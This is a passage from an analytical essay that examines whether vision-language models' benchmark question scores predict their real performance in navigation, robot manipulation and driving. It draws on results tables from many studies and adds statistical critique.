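Another fault affects questions about whether an object went out of view. Each question has a list of frames that are supposed to contain the evidence, and in the replay condition the model receives only those frames. In one training-set example, a bed is visible in the first two frames and absent from the rest, but the list contains only the first two. The correct answer is that the bed disappeared, yet both frames in the replay show it. On this question type, the model scored 39.6% with the replay and 61.8% after its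 own failed search.

In 69 of the 116 questions about how many rooms the robot entered, the number of frames in the list equals the correct answer. Answering with the number of frames, without looking at them, would therefore score 59.5%, compared with 39.7% for always choosing the most common answer. The model scored 68.1% with the replay.

The missing frames lower the replay score, and the picture count probably raises it. Without these two question types, the replay leads the closed loop by 13 to 14 points instead of 11.9, so the faults don't explain the lead. But the replay both follows a good route and selects the relevant pictures, and the experiment doesn't separate the two benefits.

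### How much of the failure came from the setup

The agent had little chance of finding anything. At each step, it received only the current picture and the type of object to look for. It had no record of its earlier actions, so it could turn left and right repeatedly with nothing in its input to show this. The program also ended a run after eight consecutive steps without a change of position, including turns on the spot. Each turn was 45 degrees, so looking all the way around would end the run. This rule ended 172 of the 200 runs.

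MomaGraph-R1, a model specialised for planning household tasks, also reached no targets under the same rules. The program asked it questions only after it declared its search finished, so it answered 128 of the 800. It got 54 right, which is 42.2% of those it answered but only 6.8% of all 800.

The experiment therefore shows that a question score can hide a complete failure to navigate, but it is weak evidence of how well VLMs can navigate. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 newer and mostly much larger models similarly basic controls (forward, left, right and stop) and one forward-facing camera. Each model could use its history and decide when to look again. Their success rates ranged from 38% to 83% on 100 episodes of following written directions through simulated buildings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best, and a person using the same controls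 reached 94%.

### Whether better answers go with better navigation

*NavBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark, has 3,200 questions about navigation and 432 episodes in which the model has to navigate. In the questions, the model matches a route to one of five written instructions, identifies the last instruction completed on a partial route, or works out how a single movement changes the view. The episodes are also multiple-choice, because the model picks its next position from a list at every step, but each choice determines the next options.

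| Model | Matching | Progress | Single movement | Question average | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.3% | 42.9% | 65.8% | 53.3% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.3% | 29.9% | 59.0% | 46.4% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.6% | 31.2% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 25.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 62.8% | 28.5% | 28.1% | 39.8% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.8% | 21.3% | 50.6% | 38.6% | 15.5% |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 67.3% | 23.4% | 11.3% | 34.0% | 13.4% |
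| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 31.2% | 26.6% | 39.0% | 32.3% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 36.0% | 23.4% | 29.1% | 29.5% | 15.8% |
| Random choice | 19.3% | 25.4% | 29.3% | 24.7% | 10.3% |

The last column averages the success rates on easy, medium and hard episodes. For Llama, *NavBench* reports a question average of 14.75%, exactly half the average of the model's three scores, so the table uses the recalculated figure.

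*NavBench* concludes that comprehension and execution are strongly linked. Across the eight models, the two averages correlate at 0.84, but this depends on the three best models, and the correlation is slightly negative among the other five.

Success in the episodes also correlates more strongly with some types of question than others. The correlation is 0.93 for the progress questions and 0.81 for the single-movement questions, but −0.03 for matching routes to instructions. InternVL2.5-2B was the best at matching, yet it completed few more episodes than random choice would. A model following directions has to track which instruction it has just finished in order to stop at the right point, but it never has to choose among five descriptions of a completed route. Eight models are too few for precise correlations, and InternVL2.5-2B's score on single movements is so far below chance that parsing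 failures may have affected it.

The newer models show a similar overall link. Zhou and colleagues also had their 14 models explore houses and answer questions about them, and the models' accuracy correlated at 0.81 with their success at following directions. Qwen3.8-Max was an exception, following directions better than five of the other models but scoring lowest on the questions, at 52%. Because the models had to explore to answer these questions, the correlation doesn't show whether a test with ready-made pictures would predict navigation equally well.

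*Embodied4C* supplies the views, then has the same models control a car, a drone or a robot arm. The table averages the question scores that Sohn and colleagues give for four kinds of understanding and compares them with the control scores:

| Model | Car: questions | Car: control | Drone: questions | Drone: control | Arm: questions | Arm: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.5 | 16.8 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 65.8 | 11.5 |
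| GPT-5-mini | 49.0 | 31.3 | 49.1 | 31.3 | 64.5 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3 | 18.9 | 34.1 | 27.5 | 53.8 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 47.6 | 19.6 | 33.4 | 24.6 | 57.6 | 5.0 |

All scores are out of 100, but the two scales differ. On a control task, the model earns 100 points if it meets every condition, and otherwise up to 50 points depending on how much closer to the target it ends up. A control score of 30 therefore doesn't mean the model completed 30% of the tasks.

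GPT-5 answered the driving questions slightly better than GPT-5-mini but drove worse. Sohn and colleagues take GPT-5-mini's higher overall score as a sign that linking vision to language well matters more than model size. The driving result supports this only weakly, because each model attempted each of the 58 tasks once. With about 19 tasks per machine, one more completed task can add 5 points, so three tasks could account for the whole difference in driving.

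The pattern across machines was more consistent, with all four models scoring highest on questions about the robot arm and lowest on controlling it. A developer who used the question scores to choose a machine for any of these models would have chosen the one it controlled worst.

### Finding the evidence

*Where to Look* (2026) notes that spatial tests usually ask where things are, but not where to look next. In *Theory of Space* (2026), GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when the model had to gather the information itself.

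Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking in Space*, measured this effect in 23 models, including recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their 994 questions concern distances and directions between objects in 72 real indoor scenes. A model starts with one view and may take up to 40 steps, moving between photographs of the scene. The same model also answers the questions from 40 random views, and from the shortest route that shows everything it needs:

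| Model | Random views | Shortest useful route | Own exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.6 | 89.7 | 68.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 76.9 | 86.9 | 55.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.4 | 85.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 73.4 | 31.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53.0 | 75.3 | 45.2 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra scored practically the same with supplied views, but Opus scored 19 points higher when they had to explore. Qwen3.8-27B did much better than Claude Haiku 5.5 with random views, but much worse when the models had to explore on their own.

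Memory accounts for part of Terra's drop. During exploration, a model could see only its starting picture and the eight most recent ones, but when the views were supplied, it saw them all at once. Terra scored 0.78 on questions whose evidence was still in view and 0.26 on those whose evidence was no longer in view. Opus fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. Terra's choice of where to explore still helped, as it scored 17 points higher than with a random walk under the same memory limit.

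The scoring rule also favours Opus, because declining an answerable question earns nothing. Terra attempted only 61% of the answerable questions and scored 87% on those, while Opus attempted them all and scored 79%. In 37% of its episodes, Opus wrote that an object had never been in view and then guessed anyway. Terra correctly declined 84% of the questions about objects that Liu and colleagues had removed from every available view, and Opus declined none. If an operator asks whether a landing site is clear, a model that reports having no view of the site may be more useful than one with a higher score.

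*HumanCLAW* (2026) had VLMs control a simulated human body and found that getting a target into view was a bigger problem than recognising it. GPT-5.5 had the target in view at some point in 63.2% of episodes and acknowledged it in 55.1%. Perfect recognition would therefore have raised the acknowledgement rate by about 8 points, while in nearly 37% of episodes the target never came into view.

### Choosing moves without a list

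A multiple-choice question also gives the model a list of possible actions. Zhou and colleagues tested how much such a list helps by replacing the basic controls with a choice among suggested positions. A separate trained program produced these positions from a panoramic view. Qwen3.5-4B's success at following directions rose from 5% to 43%, and GPT-5.5's rose from 46% to 67%. The strongest models hardly changed, with Claude Opus 5.5 going from 82.3% to 83.7% and Fable 5.1 from 83% to 81%.

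The weaker models may also have improved for reasons other than the list, since the program had a wider view than the forward-facing camera and one suggested position can replace several small movements. Still, for a small model of the kind a drone might carry, success depended heavily on whether another program narrowed down the choices. A test that always supplies options can't detect this dependence.

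*SCOPER* (2026) found a similar effect in household tasks, where VLMs direct a shared low-level controller. The best of ten models completed 42.1% of tasks when it could ask the system to search for an object by name. Every model completed fewer tasks when it had to find objects itself and point to them, even with three times the budget.

### How errors accumulate over steps

A single question counts one decision, but a mission needs many. Suppose a drone has to make 20 correct choices, a model gets each one right with a probability of 95%, its errors are independent, and any error ends the mission. The probability of success is

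0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

To succeed in 90% of missions, the model would have to get 99.5% of its choices right. A 400-question benchmark can barely distinguish such a model from one that gets 98% right, although the second would succeed in only 67%.

The model succeeds much more often if it can recover from its mistakes. If it notices and corrects four out of five, only 1% of its choices end the mission, and success rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Correcting half gives 60%. Raising the accuracy of each choice from 95% to 97% without any recovery gives 54%, so in this example correcting half of the mistakes raises success more than adding two percentage points of accuracy.

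Corrections use time and battery charge. Suppose every mistake can be undone, but takes the drone one step back and requires one correct step to return. Each mistake then adds two steps to the mission. With enough charge for exactly 20 steps, the success rate is still 36%. With enough for 22, the drone can afford one mistake, and the probability of success is

0.95²⁰ + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95²¹ ≈ 0.36 + 0.34 = 0.70.

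The second term covers the 20 places where the mistake could occur, with the other 21 steps correct. With enough charge for 24 steps, success reaches 89%. A drone that starts with a nearly empty battery gains little from being good at recovery.

Real errors are rarely independent. If a model gets every choice wrong in fog and every choice right in clear weather, and 5% of missions are foggy, it makes 95% of its choices correctly and also completes 95% of its missions. An error can also make later errors more likely, as when a wrong turn takes the drone somewhere unfamiliar and its accuracy falls below 95%. Questions taken from successful flights don't measure accuracy in such places, because the recorded drone never went there.

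Tests of older models are consistent with the idea that errors accumulate, but they don't separate this from other causes. *EMBODIEDEVAL* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 328 tasks in simulated homes, shops and offices. People completed 97% of the tasks, and GPT-4o, the best model, completed 25%. Success fell as tasks required more steps. But longer tasks also produce longer histories, and the paper found that showing Gemini 1.5 Flash more past images lowered its scores on most kinds of task.

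Allowing more steps helped at first, then made little difference. Extra steps are useful only if a model detects its mistakes, and Cheng and colleagues describe agents that walked in circles or repeatedly picked up the same object. In tests on a low-cost robot arm, *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that models with similar success rates could differ substantially in how well they recovered.

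### Decisions that arrive too late

A drone keeps moving while the model controlling it thinks, unlike a benchmark question, which stays the same. At 10 metres per second, the drone covers 30 metres during a three-second decision. An instruction to turn at the next gap may be correct for the picture the model received but dangerous by the time it arrives. A faster model could therefore fly better despite a lower question score.

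Many closed-loop tests don't measure response time either. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiments, looking around did not advance the simulation, so a model was not penalized for taking longer to respond. Sohn and colleagues leave response time to future work. The high success rates on indoor navigation therefore apply to situations in which a delay does no harm.

### Acting well and answering badly

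The opposite mismatch occurs in models that developers have trained to control robots. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5, a VLA, on 16 simulated tasks with blocks, cylinders and bowls. It completed 89% of the tasks in the arrangements it had practised, but the VLM inside it correctly answered only 3 of 20 questions about the objects' colours, identities and positions. The VLM that π0.5 was built on had answered only 1 of the 20 correctly, so the control training had not destroyed an earlier ability.

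For a robot that repeats the same tasks in the same place, the low question score would underestimate performance. The score was a better guide when conditions changed. π0.5 completed only 19% of tasks when the objects were rearranged and the instructions reworded. Guo and colleagues conclude that models like this treat an instruction as a label for a practised movement instead of understanding its meaning.

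High acting scores can also come from shortcuts. *LangForce* (2026) describes a controller that received the camera images but not the instructions. On three groups of tasks from LIBERO, a common robot benchmark, it succeeded 86% to 99.6% of the time because each scene had only one task. On a fourth group, where several tasks shared the same scene, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for a controller that received the instructions. Testers can check for this shortcut by removing the instruction, much as they remove the image in a blind test.

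## Whether better question scores lead to better robot control

Developers usually make a VLA by training a finished VLM further on recordings of robot movements. Question scores are the easiest guide to which VLM to start from. Higher scores may predict which VLMs will become better robot controllers. Training a VLM on questions about space and objects may also help it learn to move a robot. But the scores could predict control even if that training has no effect on it. For example, a company's models may be good at both because they were trained on large and varied data, while extra practice on questions improves only their answers.

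### Nine VLMs turned into controllers

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction on nine open VLMs. They added an input token and a small network to each one. The network converts the model's internal state at that token into a short series of arm movements. These additions make up less than 1% of the parameters. They then trained all the weights of every model on the same robot recordings, with the same settings within each simulator. Every controller received one camera image and a written instruction, so consistent differences in control should come from the VLM.

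In Calvin, the first of three simulators, each controller attempted 1,000 sequences of five tabletop tasks in a scene absent from its training data. The score is the average number of tasks completed per sequence. In SimplerEnv, each controller was trained on recordings of a real robot arm and then made 24 attempts at each of four tasks. In Libero, each controller made 50 attempts at each of ten longer tasks.

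| VLM | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv | Libero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4 | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.8 | 3.86 | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
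| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

Kosmos-2, the smallest model and one that dates from 2023, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv.

Zhang and colleagues compared these results with a general question score for each VLM. For the Qwen models, it is the average of 18 published benchmark results, including ERQA, VSI-Bench and MMStar. The intervals below are approximate and treat the nine models as independent:

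| Simulator | Correlation with general question score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Calvin | 0.84 | 0.39 to 0.97 |
| SimplerEnv | −0.36 | −0.83 to 0.40 |
| Libero | −0.19 | −0.76 to 0.54 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a VLM's general capabilities poorly predict how well it performs as a controller. The data support a weaker claim, that question scores don't predict control reliably across simulators, because the intervals for SimplerEnv and Libero are wide enough to include moderately positive correlations.

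Much of the variation between controllers on those two simulators may also be due to chance. With 96 attempts per controller on SimplerEnv, the results of equally good controllers would vary with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and the observed standard deviation is 5.7. On Libero, seven of the nine results lie between 43.0% and 46.8%, a range smaller than the margin of error on a difference between two controllers, which is about 6 points. Noise of this size pulls a correlation with question scores towards zero.

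The high correlation on Calvin mostly reflects the gap between two groups of models. The six Qwen models all scored above 3.8, and the other three scored below 3.6. The weaker group includes PaliGemma and Kosmos-2, which are not general-purpose models and had results on only a few of the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues lowered their general ability scores to compensate, so the correlation also depends on the adjustment they chose.

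Pretraining on images and text clearly helps robot control, even if the benchmark average is little help in choosing a VLM. When Zhang and colleagues trained three of the same networks from random initial weights, the networks' Calvin scores fell from 3.5–4.1 to 1.1–1.8.

### The opposite conclusion from the same robot runs

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *RoboBench*, conclude that question scores can guide the choice of a VLM. Their benchmark has 6,092 questions about robot tasks, 1,895 of them multiple-choice. Scores on the multiple-choice questions depend much more on the images than VSI-Bench scores do. GPT-5.4 scored 56.2% on the perception questions with images and 27.1% without them.

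One paper correlated six groups of multiple-choice scores with robot control performance for eight VLMs, all among the nine that Zhang and colleagues tested. Its Calvin and Libero results match those in *VLM4VLA* apart from rounding, so the two papers appear to use the same robot runs.

| What the questions ask about | Calvin | Libero |
|---|---|---|
| Objects' properties and uses | 0.88 | 0.01 |
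| Space, time and causes in a scene | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| The robot's type and viewpoint | 0.63 | −0.07 |
| Where to touch an object and how to move it | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Where to position the robot's base | 0.08 | −0.68 |
| Why a movement failed | −0.06 | −0.26 |

Luo and colleagues suggest that the simulators reward different abilities. Calvin tests controllers in an unfamiliar scene, so recognising objects should help there, while Libero keeps the same tabletop and requires more precise handling. That is plausible, but the Calvin correlation again comes from a gap between two groups of models. The two PaliGemma models scored 17% and 18% on the object questions, while the Qwen models scored 41% to 52%. Among the six Qwen models alone, the correlation is −0.23, so the questions would not help a developer choose between them.

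PaliGemma's low scores may also reflect the answer format. Its makers designed it to be trained further on particular tasks, so it may have struggled to follow the instructions for choosing an option. If so, the 0.88 partly measures skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

### What eight models can settle

A standard test of whether a correlation differs from zero calculates

*t* = *r* × √(*n* − 2) ÷ √(1 − *r*²),

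where *r* is the correlation and *n* is the number of models. With eight models, *t* must exceed 2.45 to reach the usual 5% threshold, which requires a correlation above 0.71 or below −0.71. Neither of the larger Libero correlations, 0.68 and −0.68, passes. The negative one depends almost entirely on Qwen3-VL-2B, which did worst on the questions about the robot's base and best on Libero. Without that model, it shrinks to −0.17.

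The two largest Calvin correlations pass the 5% significance threshold, but Luo and colleagues calculated 12 correlations. If no real relationships existed and the 12 tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed. Dividing the threshold by 12 corrects for this. The correlation for object questions still passes, but the one for scene questions does not.

A small sample can also miss a real relationship. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of eight models would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 29 models. Those models would also need to be reasonably independent, whereas six of these eight come from one developer.

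### Practising questions before learning to move

Researchers can test whether better answers cause better control by training a VLM on questions, converting it to a VLA and comparing it with a VLA made from the same model without that training. Zhang and colleagues did this with two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and seven kinds of extra training. Six used questions or similar language tasks, such as pointing to a location, judging distances and planning a robot's task. The seventh combined general questions with generating images, depth maps and object outlines.

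All seven lowered the Calvin score, by 0.01 to 0.18 tasks per sequence, though most of these drops are within the margin of error of about 0.15. The VLMs did get better at the tasks they were trained on. Training on Robo2VLM, a multiple-choice set built from real robot recordings, raised performance on its test questions by 60%, but the resulting controller completed 0.10 fewer tasks per sequence. Training on 332,000 spatial questions raised the VSI-Bench score by about 15% and left control unchanged. Some of that gain may not reflect spatial ability, since Brown and colleagues found that such training can raise VSI-Bench scores almost as much when the model can't see the video.

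Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*. They trained copies of Qwen3-VL-4B on seven types of material, with 800,000 examples of each. To preserve what the model already knew, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves most of the original ones unchanged. They turned each copy into two VLAs, one with a simple network for producing movements and one with a more powerful diffusion network. The table gives the change in success rate for the simple network first and the diffusion network second. RoboCasa is a simulator in which a humanoid handles household objects.

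| Extra training | Libero | SimplerEnv | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (success rate) | 92.4% / 91.8% | 45.8% / 50.5% | 49.5% / 51.7% |
| Grounding (locating named objects) | +3.2 / +2.4 | −1.0 / +0.3 | +0.9 / +1.0 |
| First-person views | +2.9 / +1.2 | −2.6 / −0.7 | +0.4 / +0.3 |
| Robot movements as text | +3.0 / +1.6 | −1.8 / −0.9 | +0.5 / +0.6 |
| Spatial relations | +0.6 / +0.6 | −4.4 / −0.6 | −0.3 / −1.7 |
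| Camera position | +0.8 / +0.8 | −2.8 / −3.9 | −1.6 / −1.0 |
| Events in video | +4.0 / +1.3 | −7.6 / −1.4 | −1.6 / −1.0 |
| Planning | +2.8 / +1.0 | −8.0 / −2.4 | −2.0 / −0.6 |

Grounding produced the most consistent gains, improving results in five of the six comparisons. Its two gains on Libero exceed the margin of error of about 2 points. Its gains of about 1 point on RoboCasa are within the margin of error, and the margin on SimplerEnv is about 8 points. These margins don't account for variation between training runs.

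Grounding helped more when conditions changed. On a version of Libero with altered layouts, lighting, camera angles and instructions, grounding raised success from 62.5% to 69.5%. Combining grounding with first-person views gave the best results on RoboCasa, 51.5% and 53.5%. Adding more question types removed the gain, and an even mixture of all seven types gave 49.1% and 50.4%, slightly lower than with no extra training.

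How Lin and colleagues updated the weights mattered more than the choice of questions. When they retrained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the VLM became better at the practised questions and worse as a controller:

| Extra training | Practised questions (0 to 10) | Average of MMBench and MMStar | Average control success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 73.3% | 71.4% |
| Grounding, LoRA | 5.6 | 73.5% | 73.2% |
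| Grounding, all weights | 6.8 | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| First-person views, LoRA | 5.1 | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| First-person views, all weights | 7.2 | 54.4% | 67.8% |

MMBench, like MMStar, is a general multiple-choice test with images. A developer who looked only at the practised questions would pick the worse controller in both pairs. An 18-point drop on the general tests would have revealed the problem. General scores may therefore be more useful for detecting damage to one model than for ranking different models, but the evidence is limited to five versions of one VLM.

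### Reasoning as a link between answers and movements

Training on robot recordings may teach a model to go straight from image to movement without using much of its existing knowledge. Embodied chain-of-thought trains the model to reason in writing before it acts, covering its goal, plan, current subtask, visible objects and next movement.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), from Xiaomi Robotics and several universities, compared nine VLMs with and without embodied chain-of-thought reasoning. On VLABench, a simulator whose tasks include indirect instructions and everyday knowledge, the correlation between general question scores and average success was 0.17 without reasoning and 0.91 with it. Reasoning raised the average success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest of the nine on general tests, from 18.0% to 30.0%.

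The correlation is stronger partly because the weakest models got worse. PaliGemma-2 fell from 19.5% to 14.0% and Florence-2 from 18.7% to 13.7%, perhaps because they wrote poor reasoning and then acted on their mistakes. Among the other seven models, the correlation still rises from about zero to 0.68, but with so few models it would have to exceed 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level.

The differences between the nine models' scores without reasoning may also be mostly noise. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 24.4% in this comparison but 19.0% in another of the team's experiments without reasoning. That 5.4-point gap is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst of the nine models.

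Qwen3-VL-4B's success rose by 4.1 points when it learned to write the next movement, such as "move left 4 cm, keep gripper open", but fell by 1.2 points when it learned to write only the goal. Learning to write all the fields raised success by 8.2 points. If reasoning does let a stronger model's advantage transfer to robot control, it seems to need a step that connects the plan to the arm's next movement.

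The Libero results in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* also contradict those of Zhang and colleagues. Both papers tested six of the same VLMs on the same ten long tasks, without written reasoning. The general scores reported in *Revisiting* have a correlation of 0.84 with task success in that paper, but −0.06 with task success in Zhang and colleagues' results. PaliGemma-2 came last of the six in *Revisiting* and tied for second in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

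The choice of models can't explain this difference, so the training method probably does. Zhang and colleagues added a network that outputs movements, while the Xiaomi-led team had the VLM write movements as tokens, the way it writes words. Using tokens could preserve more of what the VLM learned from text, but the training schedules also differed. A correlation measured with one way of building VLAs may therefore not hold for another.

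### Answering multiple-choice questions with a robot arm

In *RoboSemanticBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot answers a question by picking up a block. The instruction contains an arithmetic, word or general-knowledge problem and four or ten possible answers, each matched to a lettered block. The robot always needs the same kind of grasp, but the correct block depends on the question and on how the letters are assigned. The researchers trained nine VLAs on demonstrations that used different questions from the tests, then ran 500 episodes per test.

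The score separates choosing from grasping by dividing the rate of correct choices by the rate of grasping any block, with the usual adjustment for chance. Eight of the nine VLAs averaged between −19% and 3%. The best, π0.5, averaged 5%. On four-option arithmetic, it grasped a block in about 98% of episodes and succeeded with the correct one in 33%. This is clearly better than the 25% expected from random choice, but very poor for two-digit sums.

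Scores far below zero need another explanation, because a robot that ignored the question should average about zero. On the general-knowledge questions with four options, GO1 grasped a block in most episodes but succeeded in only one of 500. Yu and colleagues define success in one place as grasping the correct block and in another as moving it into an answer zone. If the program counted a grasp as soon as the robot picked up a block, but counted a success only once the correct block was in the zone, then picking up the correct block and dropping it would be scored as a wrong choice, and the test would underestimate how often the weaker robots chose correctly.

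Yu and colleagues argue that the questions are easy for modern language models, since Qwen3-4B scores over 85% on the school problems that the word questions are based on. But some of these VLAs are built on weaker models. π0, for example, is built on PaliGemma, which may never have been able to solve such problems. Showing that a VLA lost knowledge requires comparing it with its own VLM before conversion. Even then, a low score could mean either that the VLM lost the knowledge during conversion or that the part producing the movements didn't use it.

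### When the model only plans

All of these experiments turn the VLM into the controller, and most of the main comparisons retrain all its weights to do so. A planner such as Gemini Robotics ER 2 instead keeps its weights and passes instructions to a separate VLA, so it can't lose knowledge by being converted into a controller. Its output is a decision in words, much like an answer to a question.

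A planner also needs less visual precision, because it must recognise the carrot and the plate but doesn't have to place the gripper to within a centimetre. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the difficulty of conversion to the part of the VLM that processes images. When they kept that part fixed during robot training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's Calvin score fell from 4.06 to 2.82 and PaliGemma-1's from 3.51 to 0.50. They conclude that a model needs different visual information to guide an arm than to answer questions.

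These are reasons to expect question scores to predict planning better than they predict movement, though a poor controller can hide differences between planners. Suppose a task has five subtasks and the controller completes each one 90% of the time. Even a perfect planner would succeed in only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of attempts. Raising the share of correct plans from 80% to 90% would raise success from 47% to 53%, and 100 attempts per planner would be too few to detect that improvement.

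The closest evidence comes from NavBench and *Embodied Agents Take Control*, which link question scores to navigation performance. Both used VLMs without further training and had software carry out the moves the models chose. But each move is easy to execute in simulated navigation.

Luo and colleagues left RoboBench's large planning section out of their correlations with robot control. No robot carries out the plans in this section. Instead, a language model grades them by comparing them with a reference plan and working through the steps in text. GPT-5.4 scored 70.9% on these plans with the images and 73.7% without them, while people scored 54.5%. A model can therefore do well by writing the steps that usually follow from an instruction, whether or not they suit the scene.

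Tests on real robots could answer this question, but researchers have so far run only small ones that don't compare robot performance with VLMs' question scores. The Xiaomi-led team, for example, compared five finished controllers in 100 trials each, and its own succeeded in 55% and π0.5 in 53%. To test planners, researchers would have to connect many VLMs to one controller, have them direct the same physical tasks and compare each VLM's results with its question scores. About 30 models from several developers would be enough to detect a moderate correlation.

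## Driving: answers, recorded trajectories and road results

Researchers have tested driving at every level from written questions to public roads, which makes it possible to compare the levels. Each one scores something different:

| Test | What the system produces | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a scene | An option letter or a written answer | Agreement with the key or a reference answer |
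| Recorded trajectory | The car's positions over the next few seconds | Distance from the path a human driver took |
| Simulator | Steering and speed, step after step | Progress, collisions and broken traffic rules |
| Public road | Complete trips | Crashes per million miles |

Questions and recorded trajectories are open-loop tests, while simulators and roads are closed-loop.

### Questions about road scenes

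DriveLM, a large set of questions about driving, takes many of its scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore. Cars mostly go straight, and Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) found in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* that "going straight" was the correct answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own next movement.

The DriveBench benchmark uses 200 DriveLM frames chosen to balance the answers. Its 1,261 basic questions include 200 three-option items about how another road user is moving and 200 four-option items about what the car itself will do. Most of the rest require written answers. Twelve vision-language models answered the basic questions with clean images, with 15 kinds of image damage such as fog, motion blur and a blocked lens, and with black images, which amounts to a blind test. Including the versions with damaged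 images and separate questions about the damage, the benchmark has 20,498 questions.

Damage to the images sharply lowered people's accuracy but hardly affected most models. The results with black images were more mixed:

| | Other road users: clean | Black | Own car: clean | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | not tested | 69.5% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
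| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that models often answer from general knowledge and clues in the text. The questions about other road users name the camera and the object's position in the image, which hint at how the object is moving. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed and scored 50%, which suggests that this was still the correct answer to about half of those questions. GPT-4o scored only 9 points higher, even though the researchers had favoured scenes that it could interpret.

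LLaVA-NeXT lost 20 points without the images, so the table doesn't show that every model ignored them. Qwen2-VL-72B lost even more, but its score without images, 23.5%, is well below the chance level of 33%, so it may have refused to answer some questions. On questions about the car's own movement, GPT-4o scored at the chance level of 25% even with clean images, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose.

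Grading made the problem even harder to see in the written answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo marked them out of 100, and GPT-4o averaged 75.8 on planning questions with images and 73.2 without. One question asked which actions could lead to a collision with a particular object. An answer that named sudden acceleration and changing lanes got 87, although it would suit almost any scene. In another example, a single answer got 86 when the grader was given only the reference answer, 65 when it was also given the question, and 60 when a description of the scene was added. People's choices about other road users were 93.3% accurate but averaged 47.7 under this system, because the grader rewarded explanations and people hadn't written any.

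Models can also score high on driving decisions without information about the scene. *DriveAction* (2025) emphasises that models need both visual and language information to do their best, but GPT-4o chose correctly 81.0% of the time with neither, compared with 88.8% with both.

### Matching a human driver's path

Scoring against recorded trajectories requires no answer options or text grading. The system predicts a path for the car, and a program measures how far that path is from the one the human driver took.

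In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested whether their steering errors on recorded drives predicted their success on closed-loop trips. The correlation was only 0.39 in absolute value. They had excluded the half of the results with the largest steering errors, which probably weakened the correlation, because a narrower range of models leaves less variation to explain.

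Two of the models had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A single bad turn has little effect on the average error over thousands of images.

When Codevilla and colleagues added views from cameras facing 30 degrees left and right, the correlation rose to 0.77. These views resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course, so they test whether the model would steer back. With the front camera alone, sorting each steering angle into left, straight or right raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.65. This is in effect a three-option question, and it may have predicted driving better because it ignored small, harmless differences in steering.

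A better match with human driving can even go with worse driving. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used nuPlan, which turns 1,300 hours of real driving into 15-second simulations. The scores below are out of 100, and the closed-loop column is for simulated traffic that reacts to the car:

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
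|---|---|---|
| IDM, a set of rules for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Open, a learned predictor of the human's path | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 rule-based plans and picks one | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which adds learned corrections to PDM-Closed | 84 | 92 |

IDM loses open-loop points when it takes a different lane from the human driver, even if it drives safely there. PDM-Open may take the same lane as the human, but its small errors accumulate until the car leaves the road.

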